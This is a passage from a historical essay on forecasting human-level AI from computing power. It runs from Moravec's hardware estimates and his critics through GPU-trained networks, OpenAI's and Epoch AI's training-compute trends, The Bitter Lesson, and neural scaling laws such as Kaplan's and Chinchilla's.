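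For programs that work by searching through possibilities, the arithmetic explains part of the disappointment. If each step offers b choices, looking n steps ahead means examining bⁿ sequences. A thousandfold faster computer can therefore look further ahead by only:

**extra steps = log(1,000) ÷ log(b)**

A thousandfold increase in computing power lets a program search three steps further ahead if it has ten choices at each step. In chess, where a player typically has about 35 legal moves, the gain is about two moves, one for each side. Good programs skip many of the possibilities and gain roughly twice as many moves. That was enough to keep chess programs improving, since a computer can score a chess position fairly well after a short search. A program planning an ordinary day would face far more choices and have no comparable way to score the result.

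Expert systems gained even less from faster computers. An expert system with 1,000 rules gives the same answers sooner on a faster machine, but people still have to write the next rule. Muehlhauser quotes a 1984 *Fortune* article in which Minsky and the AI researcher Roger Schank argued that the celebrated systems used 20-year-old programming techniques that had become practical because computing power was cheaper. They meant this as a criticism, but it is also a small piece of evidence for Moravec's view, since cheaper hardware had made these products possible without new ideas.

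Moravec put human ability at 100 million MIPS, eight orders of magnitude above the 1 MIPS of 1990. After a thousandfold increase to 1,000 MIPS, computers still needed 100,000 times more power to reach that level, and had only a fifth of what he assigned to a lizard-like robot. His theory therefore predicted that AI in the early 2000s would be unimpressive. But a theory that predicts meager results for decades gives outsiders no reason to believe it during that time.

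The method correctly predicted that robots would get better at perception and movement. In 2004, Moravec wrote that robots had begun to succeed at tasks such as driving long distances fast, which had been "impossible dreams" before their computers reached 100 MIPS. In October 2005, a car from Stanford University's AI laboratory drove about 130 miles through the desert without a driver and won $2 million from the American defense research agency. The laboratory's director, Sebastian Thrun, credited better methods. Older programs treated their inputs as certain, whereas the car's software estimated where the road probably was and kept revising the estimate. But a program that weighs many possibilities many times a second needs a fast computer. Moravec had described the same change in vision programs in 1998 and attributed it to hardware. When new methods and faster computers arrived together,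 researchers mostly noticed the methods, which they had invented themselves.

### Missing ideas

John McCarthy had opposed Moravec's argument since 1976, and his reasons changed little in 30 years. In 1977 he told a reporter that AI needed "conceptual breakthroughs", which would require "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", with the Einsteins coming first. He expected this to take between five and 500 years. At the 2006 anniversary, he said that AI had been much harder than he anticipated and that people were "not very good right now at understanding intelligence". He thought human-level AI was likely by 2056 but not assured.

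A range from 1982 to 2477 is almost impossible to refute, though it follows sensibly from McCarthy's premise. If progress depends on an idea that nobody has had yet, faster computers do not bring the date closer, and no trend can be used to predict when the idea will come. Brooks held a milder version of this view, writing in IEEE Spectrum that growing computer power had made many problems easier but that fundamental breakthroughs were also needed. He said a machine would have to match a two-year-old's ability to recognize objects, a four-year-old's language, a six-year-old's manual dexterity and an eight-year-old's social understanding. He thought these might take ten years or a hundred.

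Others doubted that anyone could estimate the time at all. *The Singularity Is Far*, by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2008), compared human-level AI with famous unsolved problems in mathematics, which experts approach through easier questions and rarely try to put a date on. Pressed for a guess, Aaronson said "many more centuries or millennia". Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the institute that ran the Singularity Summits, objected in the comments that Aaronson was mistaking ignorance of the solution for knowledge that it was far away. But Yudkowsky also wrote that Moore's law "isn't going to work for doodlysquat on AI", so the method had doubters even among people who thought AI might arrive soon.

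The physicist Stephen Hsu (2008) raised a different objection in *The Singularity, AI and IEEE*. He accepted that computing power matters but argued that the forecasters had counted the wrong computation. Drawing on a book by the computer scientist Eric Baum, he argued that children learn quickly because evolution built a vast amount of knowledge about the world into the structure of the brain. Most analyses, Hsu wrote, consider the computing power needed to simulate a brain but not the power it took to evolve one.

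Moravec's figures show how large the second number could be. He had estimated that evolution ran at most about 10¹⁸ survival experiments. If each one used a brain of 10¹⁴ operations per second for a year, the total would be about 3 × 10³⁹ operations. A machine with the power of a human brain would need 10¹⁸ years to perform them. The true figure must be lower, since most of those animals had small brains and engineers can search more efficiently than evolution did. But even with a billionfold saving, the machine would still need a billion years. Hsu concluded that the best hope was to "cheat" by copying the brain as closely as possible. He came nearer than the other critics to the later distinction between running compute and training compute, although he drew a pessimistic conclusion from it.

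### What the record of past predictions could test

Skeptics often pointed out that AI researchers had predicted success for 50 years and been wrong each time. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) checked this record. Of the 257 predictions in the Singularity Institute's collection, 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year. He used the midpoint of a range or the year to which a forecaster gave even odds. If a forecaster had predicted only a weaker or stronger kind of AI, he used the year given for that.

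Experts writing at about the same time often gave dates for AI that were 50 years apart. The most common prediction was 16 to 25 years ahead, made in 21 of the 62 expert predictions (34%) and 13 of the 33 by non-experts (39%). Fifteen predictions had already failed, most of them from before the AI winter of the 1980s and 1990s, and these had also clustered at about 16 to 25 years ahead. Armstrong and Sotala rejected the popular idea that forecasters place AI just before their own deaths, because only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

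They had expected poor results on theoretical grounds. Psychologists have found that experts judge well when they get quick feedback on repeated, predictable tasks, but a person who predicts human-level AI gets no feedback for decades. Experts and non-experts predicted that AI would arrive similarly far in the future, but this doesn't show which individuals were right, because most of the predicted dates had not yet arrived.

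The study also did not test compute-based forecasts as a group. Armstrong and Sotala discuss a category they call "Moore's law hence AI", with Bostrom's 1998 paper as an example, but do not score it separately. They criticize it on logical grounds, distinguishing "grind", meaning steady work whose pace people can predict, from "insight", meaning new ideas that nobody can schedule. Growth in computing power is grind, so a date based on it holds only if AI needs no further insight, and they write that forecasters often skip that step. This is a more careful form of McCarthy's objection. It is fair to forecasts that simply compare two numbers, but less fair to Bostrom, who devoted much of his paper to how machines might learn as the brain does.

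The clustering is also weaker evidence against compute-based forecasts than against guesses. Someone who always feels that AI is 20 years off will name 2018 in 1998 and 2028 in 2008, while a forecaster who calculates from hardware should name roughly the same year each time. A proper test would check whether individual forecasters kept to their dates. Kurzweil passes because he kept to 2029. Moravec passes only partly, since his date for the hardware moved from 2030 to about 2025 in ten years, but he kept predicting his robots about 40 years ahead.

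AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, a cleaned version of the same collection, reports that predictions made before and after 2000 put AI a similar number of years away, so the predicted dates as a whole moved later as time passed. But the later predictions came from different people, who had chosen to speak. AI Impacts found that surveys give dates about a decade later than voluntary public statements do, probably because people who expect AI soon have more reason to write about it.

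Muehlhauser's study drew on histories and original sources, and he says he did not examine the 2000s closely. The study still bears on the skeptics' argument, because the notorious failed forecasts came mainly from before 1973, when the field's founders used their early successes to estimate how long the remaining work would take. Compute-based forecasts from the 1980s and 1990s pointed to the 2020s or later, so they could not yet have failed when people in the 2000s cited the record of bad forecasts. That record discredited confident AI researchers, and people applied it to Moravec and Kurzweil by association.

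In a follow-up, *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) examined five famous cases, including Kurzweil's 1999 predictions, and concluded that explicit models do better than expert judgment. This finding gives limited support to compute-based forecasts, which are explicit models. Critics can change one number in such a forecast and see how the predicted date changes.

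### Those who kept calculating

Anders Sandberg, who had criticized Moravec's brain estimate in 1998, produced the most detailed calculation of the decade with Bostrom. In *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap*, which the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford published in 2008, they examined what it would take to scan a human brain and run a copy of it on a computer. Such a copy should think as the original did even if nobody understands why, so the plan relies on the technical work of slicing, imaging and simulating a brain instead of the missing ideas. Armstrong and Sotala thought it was one of the few proposals that made a convincing case for reaching AI through steady technical work alone, and noted that people could test its predictions along the way.

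The price of avoiding theory is a much larger computer. How large depends on how much biological detail the copy must include, and Sandberg and Bostrom gave an estimate for each level instead of choosing one:

| Detail in the simulation | Operations per second | Earliest year for a $1 million machine |
|---|---|---|
| Groups of neurons | 10¹⁵ | 2008 |
| Individual neurons and their signals | 10¹⁸ | 2019 |
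| Electrical activity within each neuron | 10²² | 2033 |
| Chemical activity within each neuron | 10²⁵ | 2044 |

The third row requires 100 million times Moravec's estimate. In the 1998 forecasts, an error in the brain estimate moved the date by a few years, but here choosing the fourth row instead of the second moves it by 25. The dates also assume that computing power doubles about every 13 months. At Epoch AI's later figure of 2.46 years for graphics processors, the same increase, from 10¹⁸ to 10²⁵, would take 57 years. The roadmap therefore removed the need for new theory as a source of uncertainty, but made the computing power required more uncertain. Hardware was also only one requirement. In 2006, Steven Furber of Manchester University was building a network of a million simulated neurons, slightly more than a bumblebee has. He said the larger problem was knowing how a brain's neurons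 connect.

Shane Legg, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind in 2010, drew the opposite conclusion from growing computing power. Muehlhauser notes that Legg was among the people Kruel interviewed. In 2011, assuming no war or other catastrophe, Legg gave a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050. He had published a similar forecast on his blog in 2009, with 2025 as the most likely year and 2028 as the average.

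In a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Legg traced this view to reading Kurzweil around 2001. He came to believe that computing power and the quantity of data in the world would both grow exponentially for decades. Learning methods that could use more of both would become steadily more valuable, giving people a growing incentive to find and improve them. This is an answer to McCarthy because, even if ideas are still necessary, cheap computing makes certain ideas easier to discover and more rewarding to pursue. Unlike Moravec's argument, it does not depend on an exact figure for the brain, so it does not yield an exact date either. Legg arrived at 2028 by judging how long the process would take, and he gave his forecast as a probability distribution, which made clear how unsure he was.

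### Why researchers turned away

The halt in clock speeds is the most obvious explanation, and it did persuade some people. The blog post *The singularity and the knife-edge* (September 2005) cited the difficulty of dividing programs among several cores as a sign that Moore's law would "eventually grind to a halt", and treated this as a key problem for the singularity. In *Singular Simplicity*, published in IEEE Spectrum's special issue, the philosopher Nordmann (2008) contrasted chip makers, who expected limits, with believers who extended the trend indefinitely.

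Most critics, however, hardly mentioned clock speeds. Zorpette expected computers to become "stupendously powerful". The science writer John Horgan, one of the harshest contributors to the issue, accepted that supercomputers might perform 10¹⁶ operations per second, his estimate for the brain, within a decade. He objected that neuroscientists did not know how the brain encodes information. Timing also counts against the clock-speed explanation. AI researchers had rejected Moravec's argument in 1976 and again in 1998, when processors were improving faster than ever, so they are unlikely to have accepted it in 2006 even if Intel had shipped a 10-gigahertz chip.

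Weak results explain more of the loss of interest. Researchers had watched computers grow more powerful for decades while the abilities they cared about most, such as understanding language and common sense, barely improved. By October 2005, IBM's Blue Gene/L had passed Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power, and no dramatic advance in AI had followed. Defenders could correctly reply that his forecast was about much cheaper machines, but they were asking skeptics to disregard the only evidence so far.

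The association with futurism also mattered, mainly because it affected the tone of the debate and researchers' willingness to join it. Kurzweil presented his hardware curves alongside predictions of immortality and tiny robots in the bloodstream, and Zorpette mocked the immortality while barely discussing the curves. A young researcher who used the same curves risked being ridiculed too. But Kurzweil's book also introduced Legg to the argument, and critics such as Aaronson and Hsu rejected it on its merits.

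Finally, the predicted dates were too far away for correct forecasts to restore confidence in the method. In 2006, Moravec's date for cheap hardware was still 15 or 20 years away, and Kurzweil's date for passing the Turing test was 23 years away. The forecasters had offered few earlier checkpoints that measured intelligence instead of computing speed, and no one had plotted how much a learning program improves with ten times the computation. Such a measurement would have refuted or confirmed McCarthy's objection within a few years. Without it, researchers judged the method by the performance of existing AI, which gave them reasonable grounds for doubt.

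## Graphics processors and the 2018 count of training compute

Neural networks were out of favor in the early 2000s partly because training a large one on an ordinary processor could take weeks. Researchers therefore trained small ones. Raina, Madhavan and Ng (2009), in *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors*, noted that power use was limiting processor clock speeds and moved the work to a graphics card, a type of hardware developed for video games. They wanted to train networks with 100 million weights, the numbers that training adjusts, while comparable networks in then-recent papers had 1.6 to 3.8 million.

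### The same multiplication many times over

Each artificial neuron multiplies its inputs by its weights, adds up the products and applies a simple function f to the sum:

**output = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ)**

One network that Raina and colleagues timed connected 4,096 inputs to 11,008 neurons through 45 million weights. Running it on one example requires one multiplication per weight, and they processed 192 examples at a time, so each batch required almost 9 billion multiplications. No multiplication depends on the result of another, so a machine with enough arithmetic units could do them all at once.

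Drawing a picture is similar work, because it repeats the same calculation for every point. An ordinary processor uses many of its transistors to store recently used data and manage the order of instructions, which speeds up a program that follows a single sequence of steps. A graphics processor (GPU) uses more of its transistors for arithmetic. The card in these experiments, Nvidia's GTX 280, had 240 small cores.

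Moving data could still waste most of that speed, as it had on the parallel computer that Moravec tried in 1992. When Raina and colleagues multiplied two tables of a million numbers each, the card spent 0.5% of the time calculating and the rest moving data in and out. They therefore kept the weights on the card throughout training and sent over the examples in large batches. The 45-million-weight network then got through a million examples in 29 minutes, compared with 35 hours on a two-core processor. The card was 73 times faster for this network but only 13 times faster for the smallest one they timed, so researchers with larger networks gained the most from the new hardware.

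### Digits and photographs

A faster machine is useful only if larger networks give better answers. Cireşan, Meier and colleagues tested this in *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition* (2010), using plain backpropagation, a method from the 1980s that most researchers considered too weak for networks with many layers. Their best network had 12 million weights and misread 0.35% of 10,000 handwritten digits, compared with the previous record of 0.39%, set by a more complicated method.

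Training took 114.5 hours on a GTX 280 graphics card. The card ran the main steps about 40 times as fast as an ordinary processor, which would have needed around six months. The team concluded that hardware progress "may be more important than advances in algorithms and software", much as Moravec had argued.

The experiment only moderately supports that conclusion. The winning network beat the record by four digits in 10,000. Size helped, since a network with 1.3 million weights had an error rate of 0.49%, but another with 8.9 million weights trained for almost as long as the winner and still had an error rate of 0.44%. The researchers also rotated, stretched and warped the training images before every pass, so the network rarely trained on the same image twice. This required knowing how handwriting varies. For example, they rotated 1s and 7s less than other digits because the two look alike.

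In *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2012) trained a network on a much harder task, sorting photographs into 1,000 categories. The network, now called AlexNet, had 60 million weights and 650,000 neurons. Bostrom had written in 1998 that backpropagation worked for up to a few thousand neurons. AlexNet learned from 1.2 million photographs in five to six days on two graphics cards. Its first guess was wrong for 37.5% of test images, and for 17.0% the right answer was not among its first five guesses. In the 2012 ImageNet contest, a version of AlexNet had a five-guess error of 15.3%, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up.

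### How OpenAI counted

By 2018 many AI developers were training networks on GPUs, and the research company OpenAI measured how much computation this training used. Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez published the results that May in a post that later writers cite as "AI and Compute". OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* presents the data and the methods. It counts the operations used to train each system, because the authors thought this count was more likely than the speed of one chip or the size of the largest data center to reflect the power of the best models.

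They used two methods, and AlexNet shows how each works:

- **Counting operations.** AlexNet needs 0.75 billion multiply-and-add steps per image. Each step is two operations, and training takes three times as much work as just running the network. Multiplying by 1.2 million images and 90 passes through them gives about 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP.
- **Timing the hardware.** Two GPUs with a peak speed of 1.58 × 10¹² FLOP/s each ran for about 5.5 days. Assuming that they reached a third of their peak speed, the total is again about 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP.

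OpenAI aimed to estimate training compute to within a factor of two or three. It found that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012 and grown 300,000-fold from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that learned Go by playing against itself. OpenAI noted in its original announcement, in a passage AI Impacts preserves, that doubling every 18 months would have produced only a 12-fold increase.

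The 300,000-fold figure depends on one unusual system, AlphaGo Zero. Epoch AI later excluded the program when fitting its trend, because most of the program's training computation went into simulating games. In Epoch AI's table of notable models since 2010, AlphaGo Zero used only about 1,400 times as much computation as AlexNet, probably because the newer estimate leaves out those games. The largest run before 2018 in the same table is Google's translation system of September 2016, which used 14,000 times as much computation as AlexNet. That is still a doubling every three and a half months for four years. But OpenAI had reached nearly the same figure for the translation system only by multiplying its estimate by 32, because the production version had used far more data than the version whose computation it could calculate.

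### Three eras

OpenAI based its trend on about 15 systems. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) studied 123 systems in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* and found slower growth. The table compares their results with OpenAI's and with a more recent figure from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026.

| Source | Systems | Period | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Older headline results | 1959–2012 | About 2 years |
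| OpenAI | Largest training runs | 2012–2018 | 3.4 months |
| Sevilla and colleagues | All | 1952–2010 | 21.3 months |
| Sevilla and colleagues | Regular-scale | 2010–2022 | 5.7 months |
| Sevilla and colleagues | Large-scale | 2015–2022 | 9.9 months |
| Epoch AI | Leading language models | Since 2020 | 5.2 months |

The large-scale systems, which large companies trained, began with DeepMind's AlphaGo in late 2015 and used about a hundred times as much computation as other systems of the time. Mixing the two groups can produce almost any trend. The period OpenAI studied included the jump from ordinary systems to very large ones, so growth looked very fast. Alex Lyzhov's data started in 2018, after the jump, and he concluded in 2021 that growth had stalled. Sevilla and colleagues were not confident in how they had divided the systems, because they first chose the large-scale ones by intuition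 and justified the choice with a statistical test afterwards. The acceleration around 2010 is much clearer and appears in both datasets.

The figures for the years before 2010 also bear on Moravec's claim of a "big freeze" in the computing power of AI programs from 1960 to 1990. The computation used to train well-known learning systems doubled about every two years throughout that time, and OpenAI saw little sign of the AI winters in the trend. Both claims can be true, because typical programs differ from record-setting ones and a researcher with a slow computer can let it run longer. But the freeze did not affect the whole field equally, and the long-run trend for learning systems is based on only 19 examples in the larger dataset.

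### Where the growth came from

Epoch AI found that GPU price-performance doubled every 2.46 years from 2006 to 2021. At that rate, it would have risen about 36-fold between AlexNet in September 2012 and xAI's Grok 4 in July 2025. According to Epoch AI, training compute rose about a billionfold between the two systems, from 4.7 × 10¹⁷ to 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Developers got most of the difference by spending more.

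Epoch AI estimates that the cost of training a leading model has risen 3.5-fold a year, while performance per dollar has risen 1.49-fold. Multiplied together, these rates imply that training compute grows 5.2-fold a year, close to the fivefold growth Epoch AI measures. On a logarithmic scale, which treats every doubling as equal, spending accounts for about three quarters of the growth. Its share would be higher if performance per dollar had risen at the slower rate of earlier years.

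A separate analysis by Epoch AI divides the growth since 2018 by physical cause:

| Cause | Growth per year | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|
| More chips | 1.69-fold | 40% |
| Longer training runs | 1.53-fold | 33% |
| Faster chips | 1.41-fold | 27% |

The three rates multiply to about 3.6-fold, less than the 4.2-fold growth in the total, because Epoch AI lacks some figures for some systems. Developers have to pay for additional chips and for the additional months of using them. The growth in the last row isn't all savings either, since a faster chip may cost more.

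AlexNet ran on two GPUs. Google used 800 for a project in 2016, and Meta used 16,384 for Llama 3.1 in 2024, according to Rahman's *AI training cluster sizes increased by more than 20x since 2016*. At about $30,000 each, Meta's GPUs would have cost nearly $500 million. Moravec based his best-known forecast on when the necessary computing power would cost $1,000.

Researchers also had to learn to use so many chips. According to OpenAI, most training runs from 2012 to 2014 used one to eight GPUs because few laboratories had the systems to train on more. From 2014 to 2016 they used 10 to 100. Beyond 100, dividing the examples among more chips brought diminishing returns, until larger batches and faster connections between chips made it worthwhile to use more. Companies also had a commercial reason to own the hardware, since they used most of their neural-network computing to serve customers and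 could turn some of it over to training.

### Could the spending continue?

Two months after OpenAI's announcement, Carey (2018) objected in *Interpreting AI compute trends* that experiments growing this fast would soon become unaffordable. By OpenAI's figures, the hardware for the largest runs cost a few million dollars, and the world spent about $1 trillion a year on all computer hardware. Compute that doubles every 3.4 months grows 11.5-fold a year. Even if the computing power a dollar buys grew 1.33-fold a year, the hardware cost of the largest run would rise almost ninefold a year, from $5 million to $1 trillion in less than six years.

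OpenAI agreed that cost would eventually limit the trend, but thought it would be a mistake to be confident that the trend would end soon. Growth later slowed. If training compute had kept doubling every 3.4 months after AlexNet, Grok 4 would have used about 30,000 times as much as it did.

Training compute kept growing, though more slowly, for longer than some critics expected. In early 2022 Andrew Lohn and Micah Musser argued that the growth rate was unsustainable and that a slowdown might already have begun. Grok 4 used about 250 times as much compute as the largest 2021 model in Epoch AI's table. Epoch AI now puts capital spending on AI at close to $1 trillion a year, which is about OpenAI's 2018 figure for the whole world's hardware budget. Carey's argument therefore still holds, and budgets now have much less room to grow. Some forecasters expect training compute to grow more slowly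 after 2027.

### An input, not a result

OpenAI's count measured an input to AI development, the computation used for training. Ben Garfinkel, writing for AI Impacts, warned against reading it as evidence that dramatically more capable systems were coming soon. He argued that people had already seen what AI achieved between 2012 and 2018, so learning that it had taken 300,000 times more computation should make them think that progress was expensive and would slow when budgets stopped growing. He compared AI with drug development, where companies have spent exponentially more on research without finding new drugs any faster.

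A forecaster who starts from an estimate of the brain's computation would draw the opposite conclusion. If human-level AI requires a fixed amount of computation, faster growth in compute brings the date closer, however modest the results so far. Garfinkel's argument depends on a reasonably good sense of how far AI has come and how far it has to go, while the other depends on a trustworthy figure for the computation that human-level AI needs. In 2018 nobody had either. Garfinkel's argument is safer for predicting the next few years because it extends observed results, but it would fail if abilities absent at one scale appeared at a larger one.

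OpenAI, too, thought that progress depended on more than computation. It listed important results that had used very little, including the Transformer, the network design behind current language models. Training the original version in 2017 took only about 15 times as much computation as AlexNet. A ranking of that year's work by training compute would have put it far below AlphaGo Zero.

### *The Bitter Lesson*

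Richard Sutton, a pioneer of programs that learn by trial and error, made the most influential case for computation in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He argued that general methods that use more computation have beaten methods built on human knowledge throughout the history of AI, "and by a large margin". Researchers tend to work as if computing power were fixed, and add their own knowledge of the subject to a program. The program improves at once, but the gains later level off, and a simpler method overtakes it by using the much larger computers that have since become available.

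Sutton's examples are chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. In the 1970s, speech researchers built what they knew about words and the human vocal tract into their programs, which lost to statistical programs that did far more calculation. Sutton named two kinds of method that seem to improve without limit as computation grows: search, which examines many possible actions, and learning. His claim is narrower than Moravec's 1976 claim that more power would solve most problems in AI. It also has better evidence, since Sutton could point to four fields where methods that used more computation had beaten methods built on human knowledge.

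However, he chose those fields because methods that relied on computation had succeeded in them, and he did not look for projects that had used powerful computers and failed, such as Japan's Fifth Generation project. He also credited the falling cost of computation, writing that "massively more computation inevitably becomes available". Most of the growth in training compute since 2012 came from larger budgets, which are not inevitable.

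The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within a week, in an essay called *A Better Lesson*. He pointed out that people had designed the successful image-recognition networks. Networks like AlexNet apply the same small set of weights to every part of a picture, so they do not have to learn separately that a cat on the left is the same animal as a cat on the right. Making a network learn this would take more computation. Brooks also noted that Moore's law was slowing, and argued that a full count of the resources a method uses should include the human ingenuity that goes into it.

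Sutton had acknowledged in his essay that vision networks contain this built-in assumption, but he considered it minor compared with the hand-made descriptions of edges and shapes that it replaced. Brooks is right that the assumption was essential at the time, and that researchers can't use Sutton's rule to decide which assumptions to keep. But an assumption that fits nearly every photograph leaves the network far more to learn than a list of rules for recognizing cats does. Most useful human contributions after 2012 were similarly general. The Transformer, also a human invention, seems to gain a larger advantage over older designs as the available computation grows.

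## Scaling laws and the return of the argument

Sutton's examples showed that methods using more computation had tended to outperform others, but they did not show how much a program improves when its computation grows tenfold. Moravec and his critics had argued for decades without that figure. By the time Sutton wrote, researchers had started to measure it.

### Straight lines on a logarithmic plot

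In *Deep Learning Scaling Is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), Joel Hestness and colleagues at the Chinese company Baidu trained neural networks for translation, language modeling, image classification and speech recognition. For each task they used larger and larger portions of a data set, found the best size of network for each portion, and recorded the error on examples the network had not seen. In all four fields the error followed a power law:

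**error ≈ constant × (amount of data)^(−b)**

On a plot with logarithmic axes, a power law is a straight line with slope −b. The team's values of b ran from about 0.07 to 0.35, so doubling the data cut the error by 5% in the slowest case and 22% in the fastest. Better network designs lowered the line but did not seem to make it steeper. The power law held only between two limits, because a network with too little data does no better than guessing, and one with enough data is left with errors that no amount of training can remove, such as those caused by wrong labels.

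People could have made such measurements earlier. In 2001 Michele Banko and Eric Brill of Microsoft trained several programs to choose between easily confused words, and accuracy was still rising at a billion words of training text. But they varied only the amount of training text and studied only one small task.

Jared Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, added network size and computation in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, meaning a word or piece of a word. Its loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. A loss of 2.0 means that the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 14%. Kaplan and colleagues found a power law for each of three quantities, as long as the other two were not holding the model back:

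| What grows | Range tested | Exponent | Fall in loss per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights in the network | 768 to 1.5 billion | 0.076 | 5.1% |
| Tokens of training text | 22 million to 23 billion | 0.095 | 6.4% |
| Training compute | More than seven orders of magnitude | 0.050 | 3.4% |

The exponents are small, so halving the loss takes about a million times as much training compute (2^(1/0.050), or 2²⁰). At the fivefold annual growth of recent years, that increase takes between eight and nine years. Falling chip prices alone would take about half a century to deliver it. Garfinkel was therefore right to warn that progress was expensive, but the expense had become predictable, and the line showed no sign of bending within the range tested.

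Making the network deeper and narrower, or shallower and wider, changed the loss by only a few percent if the number of weights stayed the same. The comparison was mostly among Transformers, so it does not show that a network's design is unimportant in general.

Kaplan and colleagues also wrote that their scaling laws had to break down eventually, because the law for compute, extended far enough, gives a lower loss than the law for data allows. They estimated that this would happen by around 10²⁴ FLOP, give or take a factor of ten. OpenAI's GPT-3, which came out four months later, used about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, within that range.

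### How large a network, and how much text

Kaplan and colleagues' figures imply that a developer with ten times as much compute should train a network about 5.4 times larger on less than twice as much text. GPT-3 fits that advice, with 175 billion weights trained on only 300 billion tokens of text.

Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind concluded in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) that this was the wrong balance. They trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion weights, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. Size and data, they found, should grow at about the same rate, so ten times more compute should go into a network roughly three times larger and three times more text. One of their three methods was to fit this formula, where N is the number of weights and D the number of tokens:

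**loss = 1.69 + 406.4 ÷ N^0.34 + 410.7 ÷ D^0.28**

The first term is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large network and unlimited text, because nobody can predict exactly what a writer will put next. The second is the penalty for a network of limited size, and the third the penalty for limited text. Training takes about 6 × N × D operations. The table applies the formula to a model the size of GPT-3, to Chinchilla, the model DeepMind built to test its result, and to a version of Chinchilla restricted to GPT-3's compute:

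| Model | Weights | Tokens | Training FLOP | Size penalty | Data penalty | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3-sized | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3.2 × 10²³ | 0.061 | 0.251 | 2.00 |
| Chinchilla-sized, GPT-3's compute | 70 billion | 750 billion | 3.2 × 10²³ | 0.083 | 0.194 | 1.97 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10²³ | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |

The GPT-3-sized model could gain four times as much from more text as from more weights. About half of Chinchilla's advantage comes from a better balance of text and weights, and the rest from nearly twice the training compute. Chinchilla also needs less than half as much compute to produce each token, because it has fewer weights. The predictions are for DeepMind's collection of text, so they are not GPT-3's actual scores. DeepMind itself compared Chinchilla with Gopher, a model four times as large that was trained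 with about the same compute. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6% and Gopher 60.0%.

Hoffmann and colleagues attributed their disagreement with the earlier team to how that team had adjusted the learning rate during training. Tomer Porian and colleagues reproduced both results in 2024 and found other causes, including how to count the computation in a network's last layer and how to tune small models. After correcting these, Porian's team got the same answer as DeepMind.

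The formula's constants are less certain than the balance between model size and data. In 2024 Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues reconstructed DeepMind's data from a figure in the paper and fitted the formula again. They got an unavoidable loss of 1.82 instead of 1.69. With their constants, the formula predicts a loss of 2.01 for the GPT-3-sized model and 1.97 for Chinchilla, so the ranking holds but the gap is about half as large. The remaining room for improvement changes much more, with Chinchilla 0.25 above the unavoidable loss in the first fit and 0.16 above it in the second. Extrapolations over many orders of magnitude depend heavily on the unavoidable loss, which nobody has measured directly.

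### A measured link, as far as the loss

While preparing questions for Moravec in 2026, Gwern asked why hardly anyone had believed the forecasts, and whether "some experiment or proof" had been missing. Moravec did lack an experiment. He could show only that programs and computers had improved together, so McCarthy could still attribute the progress to better ideas. Kaplan and colleagues ran the missing experiment by keeping the method the same and varying the amount of computation, and they found that the loss fell predictably as computation increased.

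OpenAI also used the laws to predict GPT-4's final loss on a body of the company's own code, and the prediction was accurate. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the company made it shortly after training began, from models that had used at most a ten-thousandth of the compute.

But forecasters want to know what a model will be able to do, and its loss is a poor guide to that. In the table above, the step from the GPT-3-sized model to Chinchilla raises the typical probability of the right token from 13.5% to 14.4%. On the MMLU exam, GPT-3 scored about 44% and Chinchilla scored 67.6%. The models learned from different text, which accounts for some of the difference, but nobody would have guessed the exam results from the two losses. Sarma and colleagues list the unclear relationship between loss and general intelligence among the main weaknesses of extrapolating trends.

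There is also no level of loss that marks human-level ability. In a 2022 study by Buck Shlegeris and colleagues, people were worse at predicting the next token than even a small version of GPT-3. Measured by loss, AI had therefore passed human level by 2020, with a program that could barely do arithmetic. The scaling laws gave forecasters no target to replace Moravec's brain estimate, which may have been a bad one. Forecasters who wanted a date still had to get a target from somewhere else, and most of them went back to the brain.

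### Sudden abilities

Researchers disagreed about "emergent" abilities, and the dispute concerned how closely a model's loss tracks what it can do. Jason Wei and colleagues (2022) called abilities emergent if small models lack them and larger ones have them, so that nobody could predict them by extrapolating from the small models' results. In one of their examples, GPT-3 models scored close to zero on adding three-digit numbers until training compute reached about 2 × 10²² FLOP, and then scores jumped.

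Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues (2023) replied that much of the suddenness came from the scoring. If a model gets each digit of a five-digit answer right with probability p, it gets the whole answer right with probability p⁵. As p rises from 50% to 90%, the share of fully correct answers rises from 3% to 59%, so the score seems to jump even though the skill improves gradually. In one large collection of tests, more than 92% of the claimed jumps were found with scoring rules that gave no partial credit. With finer measures, the jumps mostly became smooth curves.

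This is partly good news for forecasters, because it suggests that abilities develop gradually and that someone with the right measure could see them coming. But the right measure is often obvious only afterwards, and a customer who needs a correct sum has no use for four correct digits out of five. OpenAI had some success predicting how often GPT-4 would solve a subset of programming problems from models with at most a thousandth of its compute, but noted that other abilities remained hard to predict.

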